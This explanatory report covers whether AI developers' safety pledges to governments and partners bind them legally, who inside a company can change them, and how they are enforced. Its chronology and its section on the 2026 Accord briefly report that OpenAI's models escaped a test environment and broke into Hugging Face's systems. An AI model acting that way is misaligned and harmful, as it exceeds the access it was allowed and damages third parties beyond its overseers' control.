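# Safety commitments AI developers make to governments and third parties: who can change them and how they are enforced

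## What these commitments are and what the law can do with them

Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable AI models have made many safety promises. They have promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, hold a model back. Such a promise is an external commitment when the developer makes it to someone outside the company, whether or not any law enforces it. The counterparty is whoever receives the promise, such as a government, an attorney general, a business partner or an outside evaluator.

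Promises called "commitments" look much alike on a company's website, but they differ in what happens if the company changes its mind. For some, the company faces only bad press. For others, it faces a regulator with the power to seek a fine, or a judge.

### The kinds of commitment

The loosest kind is the joint political pledge, in which several companies sign one text brokered by a government. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, among other things, to let both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, and to report on each significant new release. According to the text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (Associated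 Press, 2023) pointed out the day the pledge was announced that it left open who would hold the companies to account. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor it.

A strongly worded pledge can still lack legal force. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they were to define, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes that text as a private-sector proposal that no one has enacted, in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence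 of September 2026, is not legally enforceable either, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

A published safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. No other party signs it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that developers may update these policies as they learn more about the risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and judges the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. It includes them because they are the governance actually in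 operation for the most capable systems.

Signed agreements with public authorities can be different. In October 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, moved its business into a new for-profit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, and each obtained promises about safety and control. The promises appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in Delaware's Statement of No Objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises. The two documents are referred to here as the restructuring agreements.

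Memoranda of understanding can contain very different promises, so the title is a poor guide to a document's effect. California's memorandum has a clause naming the court that will hear disputes. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, also signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These gave the institute early access to major new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called them "non-legally binding", though that is a reporter's description and no substitute for reading the terms.

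Contracts with partners and evaluators usually involve an exchange, such as early access to a model for a test report. The Accord of September 2026 will need contracts of this kind, because its signatories agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company and its auditor will have to agree on what the auditor may see. Two bodies in the same group can also contract with each other. Under California's memorandum, OpenAI's for-profit company must by contract give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The SSC is the board committee that can require safeguards or halt a model's release.

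A developer can also choose to sign an official code. By signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it agrees to follow measures that regulators accept as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which applies whether or not the developer signs. OpenAI wrote a second policy, its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, to meet both this code and a California statute, SB 53, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable mission.

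The last category is public statements by executives. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". If OpenAI broke that promise, it would be hard to say when it did so or what evidence would prove it. A statement that a particular monitor runs on every internal test would be much easier to check and much riskier to make carelessly.

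### The legal ideas

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Under US and English law, most contracts need consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. What they give need not be money or of equal value. In California's memorandum, the exchange appears in paragraph 22. The attorney general, relying on OpenAI's statements and promises, "shall not object" to the restructuring, subject to conditions. The signatories also confirmed that they had authority to bind their sides. The 2023 White House text lists what the companies will do but nothing that the government gives them in return.

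A promise made without consideration can still be enforceable under the doctrine of promissory estoppel if someone reasonably relied on it to their loss. Suppose a developer promises a small evaluator two months of access to its next model before release, the evaluator hires staff and rents computers, and the developer then releases the model without giving it access. An American court could order the developer to compensate the evaluator for at least the money it wasted. English courts generally allow the doctrine only as a defence, not as a ground for suing. In either country, anyone invoking the doctrine has to show that they actually relied on the promise, which is difficult for someone who only read a safety framework and felt reassured.

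Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and California's Unfair Competition Law forbid misleading statements in business, even where there is no contract. They do not require a company to keep every promise, but a company can break them by leading people to believe something untrue, for instance that it was following a safety practice when it was not. A company may therefore be sued over a safety framework that nobody could enforce as a contract. In a suit filed in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. This long-established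 claim covers conduct that endangers the community at large, whether or not the company made a promise.

Anyone who sues must have standing, the right to bring that particular claim before a court. An attorney general can often sue on behalf of the public. A private person usually has to show that they suffered a loss or that their own rights were violated, and many complaints about safety promises fail this test before a judge considers whether the company kept them. The parties to California's memorandum are OpenAI and the attorney general, acting for the people of the state. A Californian who thinks OpenAI has broken it can write to the attorney general but is not a party.

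Damages, the ordinary remedy for a broken contract, compensate the counterparty for its loss, and they are poorly suited to safety promises. The evaluator in the example above might recover some of what it spent on salaries and computer rental, but a government that never received a promised test report may have no loss it can measure in money.

An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, is closer to what a counterparty in that position wants. Bonta is asking for one against OpenAI, and for the company to surrender any profits from the practices he attacks. A civil penalty is money the wrongdoer pays to the state, which can claim it without proving that anyone in particular lost money. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own Frontier Governance Framework.

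A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. This gives outsiders little assurance, since directors can weigh both and still choose revenue. OpenAI's new company is a PBC with a stricter rule. Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, its charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

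### Changing a policy and getting released from an obligation

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can revise it, suspend it (for a time or in a single case) or withdraw it. The company's internal rules determine who must approve a change, but publishing the document does not by itself give any outsider a veto. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI, calls the newer Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. One of its examples is outside testing: the Preparedness Framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may" obtain their input. Even if the group's comparison is right, a weaker policy is not in itself a breach of any obligation.

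California's memorandum, by contrast, ends only with the written consent of both parties, under paragraph 27. Even a unanimous vote by OpenAI's board to withdraw would not release the company from it. OpenAI could ask the attorney general to agree to a termination, or it could stop performing and answer for that in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Even if he agreed, Delaware's conditions would still apply, because they are a matter for Delaware's attorney general.

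A company can rewrite its own policy, but it needs the other party's consent to be released from an obligation it owes to someone else. If it stops complying without that consent, it breaches the obligation.

Applying the rule takes care because a counterparty can consent in advance. If a testing contract lets either side leave on thirty days' notice, a developer that gives notice and leaves has not breached it. The exact content of the obligation also matters. Paragraph 19 of the memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, but it does not require his approval. OpenAI could therefore complete a sale he opposes without breaking that promise, although he expressly reserved his other legal rights. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise describes a right to advance notice of significant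 governance changes, which is weaker than a right to forbid them.

Statutes can attach consequences to a policy that the company still controls. Under SB 53, a developer writes and can revise its own framework, but can be penalized for not following it. A developer that promises less therefore has less to violate, which is why it helps to compare a new framework with the previous one and check which of the two the statute applies to.

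A company can also be challenged over a misleading policy after rewriting it. If it misled its customers in June about how it monitored its models, a more accurate version in September may end the deception, but the company may still have to answer for the June statement.

Political pledges fit the distinction least well. The White House was plainly a counterparty to the 2023 commitments, but the text gave it no procedure for holding companies to them or releasing companies from them. Wang and colleagues observe that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, while the companies' commitments were not undone. The pledge has outlasted the administration that obtained it but still has no means of enforcement.

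### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House; eight more join in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- April 2025: OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework.
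- 27–28 October 2025: OpenAI and California conclude their memorandum, and Delaware's attorney general announces the end of her review.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces new safeguards and a coming update of the Preparedness Framework.
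- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI, alleging in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public.

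## Reading a pledge to a government: does it bind, and was it kept?

News summaries often make a pledge sound firmer than its wording. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "mandates" four layers of control that companies "must" apply, but the sentence the companies signed uses "should". Anyone judging a pledge needs the original text, and nine questions cover most of what to look for.

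### The checklist

1. Who promises? Look for a named legal entity, since one brand can cover several. Elon Musk signed the Accord for a company that different accounts call xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceX.
2. To whom? A named counterparty can demand that the company perform, or release it. If the promise is to "the public", nobody in particular can do either.
3. In what verb? A company that writes "will" or "shall" promises an act. With "should" it recommends one, with "believe" it gives an opinion, and with "intend" or "aim" it describes a plan that it may honestly change later.
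4. How measurable is the act? Two strangers with the same evidence ought to agree on whether the company did it. They could agree about "hire an external auditor by 31 December" but probably not about "implement robust controls".
5. What does the company get in return? This is the consideration that most contracts need.
6. How long does the promise last? Look for an end date, an event that ends it, or a right to leave on notice.
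7. Who settles disputes? The text may name a court, an arbitrator or an official.
8. What follows a breach? Possible answers include a payment, a court order, loss of some benefit, or nothing.
9. Could the person who signed bind the company? A chief executive can usually do so in ordinary business. Some acts, such as setting up a board committee, ordinarily need the board.

Some of these answers matter more than others. A contract with no dispute clause and no penalty still binds, because the ordinary courts will hear the case and can award damages. If the parties made clear that they didn't mean to create legal obligations, the text usually doesn't bind them as a contract, even if its wording is firm. The third and fourth questions matter even for a pledge that nobody can enforce, because the answers determine whether an outsider can tell if the company kept it.

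A pledge described as "voluntary" may still be binding. Every contract is voluntary when it is signed, so whether a pledge binds depends on whether the company is free to abandon or change it afterwards. OpenAI chose to sign its memorandum with California's attorney general, but it now cannot leave without his consent.

### Three pledges side by side

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
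|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Seven companies, later sixteen | Sixteen companies | Six companies |
| To whom | The White House | The British and South Korean governments, as hosts | The president, who also signed |
| Verb | "commit", but "intend" for the duration | "commit" | "believe" and "should"; further down, "are committed" and "will meet" |
| Measurable acts | A few, such as public reports and bug bounties | Publishing a framework | Hiring an auditor, naming a board committee |
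| In return | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end date | No end date |
| Disputes | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
| Breach | No stated consequence | No stated consequence | No stated consequence |
| Authority to sign | Not stated | Not stated | Leaders' signatures |

On this reading, a court would probably not treat any of the three as a contract. They differ more in how far an outsider could check whether they were kept.

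In their 2023 pledges, the companies often used a firm verb with a vaguely defined action. In one passage they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", along with advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues tried to turn the text into a scoring sheet and came to question whether commitments that general mean anything.

The scope of the pledge also changed between signings. In July 2023 it covered models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies joined in September, it covered models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced. Under the July wording, the pledge would not require a company to test its most capable model ever before release if a rival already had a better one, but the September wording would cover that release.

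The clause on duration is also unclear, because the companies did not specify whose regulation would end the pledge. A developer now subject to a state or European law could argue that part of its 2023 promise has lapsed, and nobody is designated to decide whether that is right.

Within hours of taking office, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had required frontier developers to share safety test results with the federal government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). That requirement was the legal duty closest to the companies' own pledge on sharing information. The pledge survived, but the Biden White House, which had promised when announcing it to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, was no longer in office.

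The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky is the most drastic in any of these texts, but each company sets its own risk thresholds, and one that sets them high enough can keep the promise without ever holding back a model. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. That promise is the easiest of all to check because it has a deadline and anyone can look for the published framework.

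The Accord has four layers. In the first, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. It watches for risks in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and is also to ensure that its models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. OpenAI had recently failed to do so; two months earlier, it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

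Confirming that an auditor exists is much easier than judging how much assurance its approval provides. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer with modest controls could pass if they run as designed. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

The fourth layer also raises the question of whether the signatories had the authority to carry it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company, and the other five signatories are also company leaders. A board usually appoints its own committees, so an executive who signs can promise to ask for one but cannot create one alone.

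### The argument over the Accord

In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations, 1 October 2026), Connor Martin makes the most detailed case that the Accord binds nobody. Martin is a former deputy director of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks, where he negotiated agreements that required companies to do certain things or refrain from them. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and he judges the Accord by the same test.

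The pledge does not bind the companies to implement the four layers, because it says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" do so. Martin remarks that any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever prove them false. He finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

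Martin's second point is that even if a company's leaders sincerely want to slow down, moving staff and computing power to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability. The Accord does not change that calculation. Martin doubts that goodwill will be enough, citing reports of heavy losses at Anthropic. A leaked filing put the company's operating loss for 2025 at $8 billion.

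He doesn't address one sentence that weakens his argument. Near the end of the document, the signatories concede that it may make sense to turn the steps into law, then add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. This wording describes their own conduct and is firmer than "believe" or "should". It still doesn't create a contract, because the companies get nothing in return and the promised acts remain vague, but a company would find it awkward to claim later that it had only expressed an opinion about the industry.

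The comparison with CFIUS also shows that firmer verbs alone would not have made the Accord binding. A foreign investor accepts conditions from CFIUS because the government can otherwise block the deal. Under the Accord, the government neither withholds nor grants anything. The closest thing to a benefit, which Martin himself raises, is possible relief from antitrust enforcement. Rivals that meet to set common standards run a risk under antitrust law, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked in September for a waiver so that laboratories could cooperate on safety. Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not pursue them. If that was the bargain, nobody wrote it down, and a signal from one administration would not bind the next or stop a private plaintiff from suing.

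The signatories defend the Accord mostly by arguing that it will raise public confidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. He thinks the layers of audit and review should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended. He also wrote that the leaders of every major American laboratory "have committed" to these layers, which would make it hard for Meta to argue later that they are only something companies "should" do.

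The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, gives a fuller defence in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that companies can adapt voluntary controls as quickly as the models change and choose a competent auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit may catch a faulty process before it hurts anybody, and if harm does occur, the record should help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The institute also argues that the government keeps some means of punishment, since the Federal Trade Commission could act against a laboratory that breaks a public promise. Its main reservations are that the document leaves open when and how the government may intervene, and how long such rules can last.

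These advantages are real for a company that wants to comply. But a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security wrote in an analysis of an earlier executive order that set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release. The defence also seems inconsistent with what some of the signatories had just been asking for. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Amodei had argued two weeks earlier that regulating every American frontier company, with outside audits and permanently embedded evaluators, would work best. Sam Altman had agreed to embedded evaluators. The Accord contains no such regulation, calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, and does not address the pace of development. Nautilus also quotes the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who objected that the signatories left "alignment"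 and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure them.

A pledge that is not a contract can still have legal effects. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories that regulators or private parties may bring deception claims if they depart from the Accord. It also identifies risks for companies that never signed. The Accord's recommendation extends to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Customers may copy the four layers into their contracts, and courts may come to treat them as what a reasonably careful developer does. Neither effect would come from the executive order that Trump signed the same day, which does not refer to the Accord.

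### What has happened since

On 4 October 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the president announced a body that would help the government coordinate with companies and others involved in AI. Two months later, on 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House's account of what the companies accepted:

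- By 31 December 2026 they agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027 they "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for those controls.
- By the same January date each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance with the Accord.

The dates help a lot with the fourth question on the checklist, because readers can now identify the day on which a company would be late, which they couldn't do in September. The answer to the third question is mixed. The verb is weaker for the step in which directors would judge whether their own company had complied, so a company that tried to convene the committee in January and failed would still have kept its word. The wording also comes from the White House, so a careful reader would want to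 see each company repeat it under its own name. The reported milestones include no penalty for missing a date.

A second voluntary arrangement is harder to judge because outsiders have not been able to read it, and so cannot work through even the first line of the checklist. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

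### Were the promises kept?

The best record of whether companies kept the Seoul pledge is a count of published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements* listed twelve companies with a frontier safety policy in 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen that signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had not signed, and six signatories were not on the list. METR catalogued the policies without checking them against the deadline, so its list is better evidence of who published at all than of who published on time, and it is not evidence that a company would hold back a model.

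Wang and colleagues examined the 2023 pledges much more closely. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and scored all sixteen companies on every one. A company got one point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

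The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), with Amazon and Meta at 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

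The weakest area was the protection of model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper's abstract puts the average at 17%, while its results section has 22.9%. The lower figure must be the right one: only five companies scored anything, three of them had two points out of three, and none had full marks, so the average could not have passed 21%. (Adobe's score has a similar problem. The text gives 36.7%, but the reported averages come out only if Adobe had 50%.)

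Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They averaged 34.4%, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Both earned it through separate memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, so the only visible results of the joint pledge on this item came through individual agreements.

The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because eight companies that made no models of that kind received full marks. This gave each of them four of the thirty points, or about 13 percentage points of its total. Every company earned points for reporting what its models can do, which also serves as advertising.

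Wang and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their method. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so a score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security that it does not disclose would score the same as one with no security. Secrecy is easier to excuse for the protection of model weights than for a bug bounty, which works only if people know about it.

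The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A score also cannot show that the pledge caused the behaviour. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 gets the same point as one that started because of its pledge. The researchers suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each part of it. This would make it easier to tell the two cases apart.

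Finally, the evidence stops at 31 December 2024, three weeks before the administration that obtained the pledges left office. The scores therefore only describe how the companies behaved while that administration could still ask them about the pledges.

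## Who inside a company can change or cancel a commitment

The leaders who signed the Accord could not create its board committee on their own. Many safety promises raise the same difficulty, because the executive who makes one may not be able to carry it out alone. That executive may or may not have the power to cancel it without others' agreement.

### From the safety team to the board

The process starts with staff who test a model and recommend what to do. At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. It cannot hold a model back; under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may approve or reject its recommendations.

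Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive jointly approve the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. Boards often delegate part of their work to committees. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is unusual because it belongs to the nonprofit's board rather than the board of the company it oversees.

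At OpenAI and Anthropic, another body also chooses directors. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Neither body manages the company day to day, so each relies on others to tell it what the company is doing.

It isn't always clear how senior a decision-maker must be. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC, but an outsider can't tell from that wording which decisions reach either body.

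### When a signature binds the company

A company acts through people, so the law needs a rule for deciding whose acts count as the company's. A person has actual authority if the company gave it to them, either expressly, as in a board resolution or job description, or by implication, because they could not do their job without it. A person has apparent authority if the company's own conduct, such as giving them the title of chief executive, leads an outsider to reasonably believe they may act for it. The person's own assurance is not enough. Apparent authority can bind a company even when an internal rule forbade the act.

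Suppose a developer's head of safety signs a contract that gives an outside evaluator two months with the next model, although an internal rule allows her to offer only one. If heads of safety usually sign such contracts and the evaluator has never heard of the rule, the contract probably binds the company. Now suppose she signs a letter giving a state agency a veto over every future release. The agency would struggle to show that its belief was reasonable, because few companies let anyone below the board give away control of their main product. It should have asked for a copy of the board's resolution. (A board can also cure the defect later by approving what she did, which lawyers call ratification.)

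The same rules can work against safety. A chief executive might promise a large customer a new model by 1 March, before anyone has tested it. If the safety staff then hold the model back, the customer could claim damages, unless it had reason to know that the framework limited what the chief executive could promise. Anthropic's policy addresses this risk by requiring the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts for consistency with the policy.

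Whether a public statement binds a company depends on more than the speaker's authority. When Altman agreed in September 2026 that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators, he was speaking on a matter that a chief executive ordinarily handles, so OpenAI could hardly dismiss the statement as his private opinion. The statement did not create a contract because it lacked consideration (something of value given in exchange), but it can still count as the company's own under deception law.

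### What Delaware law reserves to the board

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the charter says otherwise. Officers have the powers the board or the bylaws give them. Some actions require the board itself, including creating a board committee, approving a merger agreement and proposing a change to the charter. Mergers and charter changes usually also need a stockholder vote. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, is a Texas one. Those states also put the board in charge.

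Safety frameworks are not on the list of reserved acts. A board may keep the power to approve changes or leave it to the chief executive, and a majority of directors can usually reverse that choice later. How hard it is to remove an approval right therefore depends on the document that contains it. Executives can rewrite a policy that the board has left to them. If the right is in the charter, removing it takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote, and if it is in a contract, the other party has to agree.

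Since August 2024, section 122(18) of the Delaware General Corporation Law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise its stockholders, by contract, that it will not take certain actions without the approval of a named person or body. A board can therefore bind its successors to a safety commitment more firmly through such a contract than through a policy.

### The approval rules compared

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The last four rows describe 2025 editions. Companies replace these documents often, so readers should check for a newer version before relying on those rows.

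| Company and edition | Who approves changes | Who can let a risky model through | Who is consulted or told | Can anyone outside management block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Leadership, which may reject that advice | The SSC oversees decisions | Possibly the SSC, whose approval right has no published scope |
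| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Those two executives; in some cases the board and the Trust must also approve | The Trust, on changes; the board and the Trust, on risk decisions | The board. The Trust has no veto but elects most directors |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Management | Internal governance bodies, which judge the safety case | Governments, which Google "aims" to inform of serious unmitigated risks | No outside body has that right |
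| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Management | Senior leaders | Internal reviewers and outside experts | No outside body has that right |
| xAI, August 2025 | Management | Management | Staff assigned to particular risks | No outside body has that right |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Management, after review by the Chief Responsible AI Officer | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives receive the test results | No outside body has that right |

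(A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In the last four rows the company's own board can of course overrule management, as any board can.)

A company rarely needs a formal exception if its executives also judge whether a model meets the standard. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model with High capability, the lower of its two danger levels, until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. If the Safety Advisory Group thinks the safeguards fall short and leadership disagrees, leadership's view prevails and the company can still say it followed its framework. Anthropic's two executives likewise make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

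Anthropic's policy has one important exception, for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger given what other developers' models already pose. If that argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk, but the policy's wording is narrower. A decision that rests only a little on what rivals are doing would not need the extra approvals, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

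OpenAI's row is the least settled. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. But the Preparedness Framework predates the company's restructuring, and as Not For Private Gain points out, it mentions neither the two separate OpenAI entities nor the SSC's power to require safeguards. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would miss the strongest check on the chief executive. The rewrite that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August could fix those omissions.

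### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that legal form alone does not determine who picks the directors. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this, basing it on a special class of shares (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose power over the board would grow in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

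The Trust can now elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board seats, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. The Trust's shares carry no right to profits and generally no vote on other matters. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to act through the directors it elects, replacing them if they refused.

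A majority of authorised board seats does not guarantee a majority of votes, because seats can be vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed account of the board before the share sale. In October 2026 the board had seven seats. The common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the preferred stockholders had elected one director, and the Trust had filled three of its four seats. With the fourth vacant, the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie. He could therefore have won a vote against every director the Trust had elected if the other two stockholder-elected directors supported him. The Trust could have prevented this by filling its vacant seat. After the share sale, a vacancy could still leave the Trust without a working majority, because the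 filing also counts authorised seats.

Outsiders also cannot check how secure the Trust is, because the trust agreement isn't public. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. loops found that converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's consent, and presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve the Trust. If so, a counterparty relying on the Trust's oversight should ask how large that majority must be.

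Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust loses its shares. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. But the loss would remove the body most likely to replace directors who neglected that duty.

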